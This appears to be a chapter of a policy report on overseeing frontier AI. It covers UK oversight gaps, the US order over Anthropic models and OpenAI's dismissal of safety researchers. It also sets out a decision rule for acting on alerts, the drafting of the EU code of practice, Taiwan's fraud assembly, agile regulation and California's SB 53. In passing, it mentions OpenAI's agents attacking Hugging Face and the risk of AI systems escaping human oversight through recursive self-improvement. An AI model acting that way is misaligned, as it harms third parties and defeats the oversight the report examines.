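### The gaps a Commons committee found

Eleven days before the letter, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) what the government could not do if the institute found a dangerous model. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

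Gaps in the law make it harder to get evidence. The government can't require companies to give it access to models, have their safety claims independently verified, produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents. Employees who want to disclose a danger also have too little protection.

Other gaps would prevent action even if the evidence were good. The government hasn't defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much, and it has no power to restrict or halt the use of a model. There are too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and too few safeguards for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights. The tenth gap is that the rules on liability and compensation after harm occurs are inadequate.

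If the institute thought a model could help amateurs attack hospitals and the developer disagreed, the institute could tell ministers, who could ask the company to wait. If the company refused, the government would have no agreed limit on acceptable risk and no power to enforce one. The committee recommends new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, and accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

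The government had been cautious about such powers. In October 2025, when asked about giving the institute binding functions, Lloyd (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. A hospital regulator, for instance, already understands hospitals. But that arrangement doesn't cover a model that causes damage inside the developer's laboratory before any hospital has bought it.

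There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the institute's researchers separate from a regulator, since companies may speak more frankly to scientists who can't fine them. The institute's access to unreleased models has depended on companies' trust. Parliament could preserve some of that trust by giving enforcement powers to another body and letting the institute give technical advice.

### What can stop a warning

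A voluntary arrangement can end at short notice. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

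The institute regained access after 17 days. At the fastest estimated rate of progress, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in that time. A company could also release a model in those 17 days. Even restored access may come late, because companies use their most capable models internally for months before outsiders can test them.

Regulatory action can also cause problems when the reason for it is secret. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it had to switch the models off. A member of the House of Lords said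 the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

This was far quicker than anything the UK could have done, but outsiders had no way to judge whether the danger justified the order. The senators who wrote the letter supported government action on AI risks but objected to the lack of process and transparency. Other governments couldn't learn from the finding, even though people in their countries might have been using the same models.

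Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a jailbreak would help criminals use it. Members of the EU's scientific panel must also keep what they learn from companies confidential, which makes companies more willing to hand over documents. But if the AI Office ignored an alert based on those documents, panel members couldn't take their evidence to the press. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conclusion, how confident the experts are and what kind of evidence they have, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Burnham published the institute's letter, which let MPs and journalists examine the argument within a day.

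A warning can also fail to reach lawmakers for mundane reasons. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair complained that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

Company employees often see a danger first, and they take the greatest personal risk by reporting it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

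The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages to METR and the policies OpenAI applied. The company may have had a legitimate reason to protect some of the information, and the researchers may have believed that METR needed it. Whichever account is right, the case could deter other employees from raising problems, because they may decide that saying nothing is safer than risking their jobs over how they communicate with an approved evaluator.

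Four days after OpenAI's announcement, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons committee why they had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such testimony is valuable, but it usually comes after the witness has lost access to the company's systems. Current employees could warn much earlier if the law protected disclosures to a named regulator. California's law gives some such protection. The regulator would also need staff who could tell a serious technical danger from an ordinary workplace disagreement.

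### When an alert justifies action

Officials who receive a warning have to judge how likely it is to be right and what they would gain by acting on it. They can't judge either from the test's accuracy alone.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Most alerts are false even though the test is fairly good, because safe models are so much more common.

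Acting on an alert is justified if

C < p × L × a,

where C is the cost of acting, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody acts, and a is the share of that loss that acting now would avert. If L is £1 billion and a is 50%, acting is worth up to about £148 million. An official should therefore order a safeguard that costs £50 million, even though the model is probably safe. Without an alert, the chance of danger falls to 1.2%, and only a safeguard costing less than £6 million would be worthwhile.

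The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance of danger after an alert | Most that acting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | £37 million |
| 5% | 30% | £148 million |
| 20% | 67% | £333 million |

The £50 million safeguard is a good investment in the last two cases but not in the first. Two officials who accept the same test result could reach opposite decisions if they started with different beliefs about AI.

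If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a second alert raises the chance of danger from 30% to 77%. In practice, the increase would be smaller because two tests often share a weakness, such as the model being able to recognise both. Still, asking for documents or testing again is a small burden, and is justified at a much lower probability of danger than withdrawing a model. The EU's procedure allows for this, because the AI Office can investigate before it demands anything more burdensome.

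Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose three more months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting would save the £50 million in the 70% of cases where the alert is false, an average saving of £35 million. But a later safeguard would probably prevent less of the harm. Ignoring the price of the tests, acting now is better if

p × L × (a₁ − a₂) > (1 − p) × C,

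where a₁ is the share of the loss that acting now would avert and a₂ is the share that acting later would avert. If the delay reduces this share from 50% to 40%, waiting costs about £30 million in extra harm, and the official should wait. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights next month and a later safeguard would avert only 10% of the loss, waiting costs almost £120 million, and the official should act now.

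The rule can be abused when the possible loss is enormous. With a loss of £10 trillion, a chance of one in 10,000 would justify spending £500 million on a safeguard that averted half of it. Someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials should therefore ask for evidence both of the danger and that the safeguard would work, and check whether reasonable changes to each number would change the decision.

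### Waiting for evidence of harm

In March 2026 a minister said that the UK government would legislate on AI "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. People disagree about what should count as evidence and what governments should do while they have little of it.

One strong argument for waiting is that experts have often been wrong about how AI would cause harm. Forecasters, for instance, greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the Active Site laboratory trial. A government that had restricted the models in the trial because of that forecast would have prevented little harm. Restrictions can also harm people, such as patients whose treatment arrives later, who are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. IFP supports some preparation for automated AI research but thinks governments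 shouldn't decide lightly to slow AI, because more advanced systems could bring economic growth and new cures. Once a law is in force, companies that have paid to comply with it may defend it against cheaper rivals, even if it doesn't work.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should rest on credible evidence about AI's risks, including how much a model adds to the dangers of existing technology, but that governments should not simply wait for that evidence. It proposes that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who investigate models. In an earlier proposal, many of the same researchers called for a plan that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. A government could then decide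 how to respond to a dangerous capability before any company had a product at stake.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the information about their models and choose what to release. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure and have happened before, so claims about gradual or unprecedented harms look less well supported than they are. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

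Casper and colleagues' strongest point is that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. If a government won't require disclosure until it has proof of harm, and companies hold the proof, the government may wait indefinitely. The UK came close to this position in 2026, when ministers wanted evidence of gaps before legislating but depended on companies' goodwill to find them. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI regulations to produce information. Their 15 goals include registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

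The history of tobacco and fossil fuels gives governments a good reason to ask who controls the evidence and who benefits from delay. Some alarms are false, though, so not every demand for evidence is a delaying tactic.

Despite their papers' contrasting titles, both groups of researchers value evidence and want governments to make companies reveal more. Disclosure requirements are the easiest measures to justify under the decision rule, because they are a small burden compared with stopping a release and they make later decisions more accurate. For example, an official can require a developer to report break-ins without having proof that its model is dangerous.

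People disagree mainly about how to treat missing evidence. Casper and colleagues' argument implies that tests and published studies catch fewer dangers than they seem to. If the test in the earlier example caught only 40% of dangerous models, a model that triggered no alert would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, almost three times as high as before. People who worry more about premature regulation tend to emphasise false alarms. If the test instead wrongly flagged 20% of safe models, a model that triggered an alert would have only a 17% chance of being dangerous. Researchers could resolve some of this disagreement by comparing past warnings with what happened later.

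Until better data is available, policymakers have to decide whether developers or the government should carry the burden of proof. Some useful products will arrive late or never if developers carry it, but leaving it to the government means people outside the company bear the risk while officials look for proof. Requiring evidence that a model adds risk beyond existing technology before regulating it puts more of this burden on the regulator, and Casper and colleagues think companies can exploit that.

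The institute's warning about recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for anyone who wants evidence of harm before regulating. The clearest proof would be an AI system that people could no longer oversee, and by then it might be too late to apply a safeguard. But a broad halt to AI research would be very expensive, and the institute's directors are highly uncertain. It would make sense to keep the burden of proof on the government for most restrictions and move it to the developer for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that may have dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's rule for unclear test results is already similar.

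## What has happened when affected people were consulted

Consultation is the usual way to give people who bear a risk a say while officials look for evidence. It has sometimes changed what a rule requires, but the number of participants alone doesn't show whether it did, because a draft can stay the same after a thousand people comment on it.

### Informing, consulting and collaborating

*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, divides engagement into three levels. Informing means giving people accurate and timely information, for example through a website or newsletter. Consulting means asking for their views, though the organiser usually makes the final decision. Collaborating means working out a solution together and sharing the decision.

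Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital informs patients if it puts up a notice, consults them if it holds a meeting with them before choosing the software, and collaborates with them if they have votes on the committee that chooses it.

Perset and colleagues think officials should consult the public only when the public can still influence the decision and leaders intend to consider the answers. Officials also need enough money and time to collect and use the answers. A hospital that consults people after signing a contract fails the first condition, even if it runs the consultation well.

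Affected people rarely become collaborators. Perset and colleagues give examples of collaboration from the OECD's own work, but these are mostly groups of government officials and AI experts, though some include trade unions and civil society organisations.

Participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that they influenced a decision, because they may feel heard by a polite official who changes nothing, or be angry even though they won half of what they asked for. Showing influence requires comparing the decision before and after the comments and considering what else could explain any difference.

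### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The largest consultation on advanced AI so far produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The code was important because lawmakers had added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the rules vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

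On 30 July 2024, the AI Office called for participants to help develop a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an online opening meeting on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text. Four working groups discussed each draft. One covered transparency and copyright, another risk assessment, and the other two technical and organisational ways of reducing risk.

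The experts published three drafts and a final version.

| Version | Risks | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | One list of six systemic risks | Developers check datasets from third parties for copyright problems |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Two tiers, one mandatory and one optional, with large-scale illegal discrimination in the mandatory tier | Same duty |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the optional tier | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get information about the datasets |
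| Final version, 10 July 2025 | No optional tier, and developers must look for systemic risks beyond a fixed list | Main duties cover only data that programs collect from the web |

The code took just over nine months from the opening meeting and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. The EU's member states and the Commission approved the code shortly before the rules took effect on 2 August.

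CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces a closing message in which the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to the drafts. The office reached a lot of people and gave them several chances to comment, but these numbers don't measure how much attention each comment received.

### Who had access to the drafters

Developers took part in the general meetings and had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with LobbyControl from interviews and leaked lobbying papers, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the workshops' invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

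In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Voting saves time, but it makes a question that only one participant knows enough to ask less likely to be considered. Article 19, a human rights organisation, said participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments and could react only with emojis. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) says participants could give feedback aloud. Both accounts may be accurate, since participants could apply in advance for a speaking slot, sometimes before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

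The Commission also promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen so she could look for allies.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Article 19, officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Under the OECD's conditions, this was too late for meaningful consultation on the main questions, although the treatment of risks did later change again.

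Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could affect what the drafters noticed. One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. The ties aren't evidence that anyone distorted a summary either, but publishing the comments next to the summaries would have let participants check.

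Companies had complaints too. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive" rules and described the working groups' leaders as members of civil society. Before the drafting began, the technology trade association CCIA had asked in *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024) for developers to participate to a degree that reflected their role, and for enough time between rounds for companies to consult their own staff.

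Google was right about the numbers and the campaigners about access. Meeting developers separately is reasonable because they have to follow the code and know which measures are practical. That justifies asking them how long a test takes or what it costs, but not giving them more say than others over whether discrimination is serious enough to test for.

### Which comments changed the code

The clearest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. Influence is quite likely, because the request was specific and the change matched it. But Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* reports that the drafters gave a different reason. They said that people use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer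 can't know about, so the companies that build products from it should answer for human rights violations. The drafters could have reached that view without help from Google and Microsoft.

The copyright rules also became weaker. Google and Microsoft objected that the earlier drafts would make them prove they had complied with copyright law, and the third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". Writers wanted stricter rules, arguing that they can't complain about the use of their books if developers don't have to reveal which books they used.

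The final version addressed some of the concerns of civil society groups. It dropped the optional tier, which they had criticised, and it requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the fixed list, including risks to fundamental rights. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament had also expressed "great concern" about the third draft. One member, Brando Benifei, said that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright and that developers had obtained important concessions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. It is hard to tell whether the drafters would have listened to the groups without the politicians' support.

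Article 19 and Google both had more influence than their feelings about the consultation would suggest. Article 19 felt that officials treated civil society's views as secondary, but the final text was partly changed in the direction it wanted. The third draft included much of what Google had asked for, even though Google felt outnumbered.

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compared all four versions of the code for the European Policy Centre, a think tank. They judge the final code an acceptable compromise and think the Commission mostly managed the process well, although the process became less open around the time of the third draft. Two of the weaknesses they identify directly affect early warning. The final version dropped protection for whistleblowers, and developers don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until they release it.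 The code did keep a requirement for outside evaluation of new models that pose systemic risk, except those similar to models already shown to be safe.

The companies had an advantage beyond access because the Commission needed them to sign. A code that no major developer signed would have been an embarrassment, and one civil society representative expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Writers had no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other groups stayed because they feared that the code would become weaker without them. Most participants were therefore consulted, while the large developers came closer to collaborating because they could withhold their signatures, even though they had no formal vote. This power was limited because refusing to sign didn't exempt a company from the law. By September 2025, Meta was the only one of the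 largest companies to have refused.

The influence of comments is easier to trace when the organiser explains how it used them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) did this on a smaller scale. Its working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. The final report summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. The summary doesn't attribute each point to a contributor, so readers can't check whether companies had more influence than others. Most submissions came from academics, businesses and non-profit organisations, which suggests that few people wrote simply because AI had harmed them.

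### The EU's Advisory Forum

The code's drafters finished in 2025, but the AI Act also provides for permanent advice from stakeholders. The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum in June 2026, along with the scientific panel that can issue alerts. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) says that the forum's members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small companies, and serve for two years. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent places, as do the bodies that write technical standards.

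The forum can advise on a wide range of issues, including standards and problems in applying the Act, but the Commission and national authorities make the decisions. A permanent body has some advantages over a nine-month drafting exercise. Members have time to learn the subject, they know who the other members are, and they can notice if officials ignore the same advice twice. But a civil society organisation with a seat still speaks for affected people, who may disagree with it or with each other.

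The forum was only six months old in December 2026 and doesn't appear to have changed any decision yet. A useful first test would be whether it publishes advice the Commission doesn't want to hear, and whether the Commission replies.

### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

In 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using faked videos of well-known people in online adverts. That March, the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss fraud and false information. It selected about 450 volunteers who together reflected the population, and they discussed the issues online in small groups. Their proposals included making platforms verify who was paying for an advert and share responsibility for victims' losses.

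In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar provisions. It requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers and to disclose when an advert uses a faked likeness of a person, and it can make platforms liable if they don't. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the assembly met, credits it with shaping the law.

The close match and the short interval make it plausible that the assembly had some influence on the law. But fraud was already a political priority, and Taiwan had tightened its rules on investment adverts in 2023, so officials probably had some of these ideas before the assembly met. The assembly may have contributed more by showing that the public would support tough rules on all adverts, which is useful to a government that expects platforms to object. Telling whether it supplied ideas or mainly showed public support would require the ministry's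 plans from before March 2024. The assembly was consultative, since its members had no vote on the law.

The subject suited a public assembly. Most people have seen a scam advert, and the main question was who should pay when one succeeds. Participants could discuss that without knowing how the faked videos were made.

### What AI companies do

Affected people could also have a say outside public consultations. Developers make many of the important decisions much earlier, when they choose what to build. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what official guidance recommends at this stage with what developers do.

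The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, but no companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system so that respondents would describe what they had done rather than what they thought was right. They interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

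| | Developers who said the system affected this group | Developers who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

At most one in seven developers whose systems affected the public had involved the public, and that figure assumes that every developer who involved the public was working on such a system. Developers were not statistically significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it. But only about five developers had involved the public at all, too few for the test to detect much.

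Developers mostly involved ordinary users (58%) and specialists in the field (23%), usually to make a product that customers would want. Only 11% of respondents said they wanted to give people affected by the system some power over it.

Developers mostly asked outsiders to try a prototype or test how easy a product was to use. The product's purpose had already been decided by then, which limited what outsiders could change. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's objectives together with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers were interested only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

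This is consultation in the OECD's sense, and it can improve a product. A user who tests a prototype might well notice a confusing button. But a rental applicant whom a landlord screens with the software isn't a user, and may never hear about the test.

The survey's respondents were mostly men in the UK, and 99 of the 130 came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may not be typical of the companies that build the most powerful models. Kallina and colleagues also advertised the study as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. If so, the true figures could be even lower. The researchers want the law to require developers to report, at the start of a project, how affected people helped set its objectives.

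### What lay people propose

Affected people are often left out on the grounds that they don't understand the technology. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* gives some idea of what people without special knowledge can contribute. The researchers chose ten harms that generative AI might cause through the news, such as manipulation, unemployment and addiction. Forty people in the United States each read three short scenarios and wrote four remedies per scenario, naming who should carry them out. After merging duplicates and removing ideas that no policy could achieve, the researchers had 228 pairs of actors and actions. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a selection of these pairs and what priority each should have.

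The first group most often assigned responsibility to governments (27% of the pairs), technology companies (26%) and news publishers (21%). Among the second group's five highest-priority remedies for each harm, however, only 10% were for governments, compared with 36% for publishers and 18% for schools. Fact-checking ranked highest, and bans ranked low.

Rare suggestions were sometimes popular. Only one pair said that technology companies should get users' consent before using their data to train systems that personalise content, but the suggestion received an average agreement score of 6.24 out of 7. An organiser who counted how often each idea came up, or considered only the ten most popular questions, could easily have missed it.

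Other suggestions show why specialists still have a role. Some participants proposed automating fact-checking, which the researchers thought the technology couldn't do. Others wanted governments to punish people who share false information, which could let a government censor its critics. Raters also liked nearly every proposal, with an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7, so agreement alone wouldn't help an official choose among them. The priority ratings varied more, which made them more useful.

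The study tested whether people could produce and rank ideas, but not whether their ideas changed anything. The researchers used a language model to turn the results into one-page summaries for policymakers. One team member with policy experience checked the summaries, but no policymaker tried using them. The participants weren't a representative sample of Americans.

So the objection about technical knowledge is partly right. Lay people can say what they want a remedy to achieve and whom they hold responsible, but someone else has to check whether the remedy would work and be legal.

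### Money, volunteers and standards bodies

Large companies can send specialists to every meeting. One person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology firms have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. Many of those organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole EU code. They had 19 days to comment on the third draft, which arrived about three weeks late and without warning.

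Participants therefore don't have an equal chance to respond just because they share a deadline. Public money for participants would help, as would giving civil society its own workshop before the first draft instead of after the third. Neither would completely remove the companies' advantage, because companies also know more about their own models. Officials can allow for this by asking companies for evidence when they say a measure is impractical.

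People who volunteer for a consultation are rarely typical of the people the decision affects. How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants to know. If one writer shows that a rule would let developers train on pirated books, her point holds whether or not she is typical of writers. But a room of volunteers could give a very misleading answer about how much risk the public would accept. Taiwan's random invitations were a sensible way to reduce this problem, though people still chose whether to reply. Random selection can also leave out small groups that bear most of the harm. A random group of 450 would probably include nobody with a condition that affects one person in a thousand, so an organiser who needs those people's experience has to invite them separately.

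Affected people may find it hardest to enter the private bodies that write technical standards. Under the AI Act, companies can show that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, comply with the law by following European standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, warned before the Act was final that this would give standards bodies a large say in how much risk the public has to accept. People from the technology industry dominate these bodies, which have little experience of human rights.

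Medical device regulation shows what can happen when such judgements are hidden. Around 2010 the Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible without considering the cost. Manufacturers couldn't spend without limit, so they still had to decide when to stop. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers continued to weigh cost against safety, but it became harder for patients to see or challenge how they did it.

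Fraser and Bello y Villarino would prefer regulators to admit that such trade-offs exist and ask affected people about them. They cite Christine Galvagna's research on what keeps civil society groups out of standards work, including a lack of money, restrictive rules on who can join, and low status for those who do. Galvagna recommends paying individuals to take part and funding a central organisation to support them. The Commission has also asked the standards bodies to involve civil society. Funding would solve only part of the problem, because standards bodies may still be free to ignore a patients' group that can afford to attend.

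## Stakeholder input in an agile regulatory process

The EU's code of practice took just over nine months to write. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete almost quadruples in that time. Agile regulators try to keep up by writing rules they can revise quickly and repeatedly as evidence arrives. Working at this speed makes it harder to involve affected people, because a patients' group often can't answer a consultation within two weeks, although a large company usually can.

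### The tools of agile regulation

The OECD adopted a recommendation on agile regulation in 2021. Its *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, drafted alongside the recommendation, advises governments to move from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn". Under this approach, officials keep measuring a rule's effects after passing it and expect to change it.

An agile regulatory process starts with horizon scanning, a search for innovations that may need new rules. Officials research which innovations are likely to appear within a set period and check their findings with companies, civil society groups and academics. They then choose the innovations with the largest effects and use what they have learned when comparing possible rules.

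A regulatory sandbox lets a few firms try something new under supervision while the regulator relaxes particular rules. For example, a hospital might for six months let an AI system order routine blood tests without a doctor's signature, as long as a doctor checks every order by the end of the day. The OECD advises regulators to give each exemption a specific purpose, an end date and safeguards for the public.

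Legislators can also write a review date into a law, which obliges officials to report on how the law is working. A sunset clause goes further by making the rule lapse unless someone renews it. A law can also state the result it requires and leave the details to guidance, technical standards or codes of practice, which officials can revise without a new law. The EU's code for general-purpose AI works this way.

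The OECD accepts that frequent analysis will sometimes be less thorough. This is reasonable when officials can correct a mistake at the next review, as Collingridge recommended, but not when a step is irreversible. For example, officials cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

### How well the tools have worked

The evidence that sandboxes help companies is stronger than the evidence that they protect the public. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for finance firms in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it, compared with firms that didn't enter. This shows that investors liked the sandbox, but not whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

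A sandbox is also too small to reveal rare harms. If the hospital's AI system ordered 5,000 blood tests without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about three in 5,000. At a million orders a year, that rate would mean about 600 serious mistakes.

A more basic problem with review clauses is that officials often don't evaluate rules properly. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* notes that member countries still lag in evaluating rules after adopting them. The OECD also examined 14 proposals for regulating AI and found that many included such evaluation, but nobody yet knows how much difference it will make in practice. A sunset clause gives a rule's supporters a reason to finish the review on time, but it also gives opponents a reason to delay it.

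Codes and other voluntary documents are easy to revise but easy to abandon. X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. The OECD's guidance recommends voluntary arrangements only where companies' interests are close enough to the government's, officials can get the data to check what companies do, and there are credible penalties for misconduct.

Flexible regulation has drawbacks even when its tools work. The OECD acknowledges that giving officials more discretion can reduce predictability, legal protection and stability. Suppose a company spends £5 million on equipment to comply with a rule it expects to last five years. If a rule change makes the equipment useless after one year, the company has paid £5 million for a year's compliance instead of £1 million. A large company can absorb this loss more easily than a small one. *An Evaluation Framework for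 National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) notes that the EU has already revised the schedule for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, through Regulation 2026/1744. Companies that had planned around the old dates had to plan again, and so did people who were relying on the protections. Regulators can limit this disruption by changing details on fixed dates and saving unscheduled changes for emergencies.

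Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, often over a technical annex that few journalists will read. The OECD suggests that an independent body oversee exemptions. Flexibility helps companies when it lets the regulator grant exemptions, but threatens them when it lets the regulator extend a rule to more companies, as the history of California's main AI safety law illustrates.

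### SB 53 and its yearly review

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

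California's SB 53 builds on the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which companies design their own precautions and others check them. Critics say the law relies mostly on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026 California created a scheme to certify independent verifiers, but developers don't have to use one.

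SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions could become outdated quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a sixth each year. If so, a developer could take a model that only just qualifies as a frontier model and, a year later, match it with a sixth of the computing, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

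The California Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers and outsiders can easily tell whom the law covers. It must also consider the views of stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list doesn't mention affected people, though the word "including" leaves room for them. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments from any interested individual, but it would consider only those it received before 1 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also warned that it might publish responses under the sender's name and told people not to include confidential information, so an employee who knew of an undisclosed danger could hardly have reported it this way.

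Even a good comment takes a long time to change the law, because the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators use a special route such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. A comment sent in May 2026 might therefore influence a report in January 2027, a bill later that year and a rule in January 2028.

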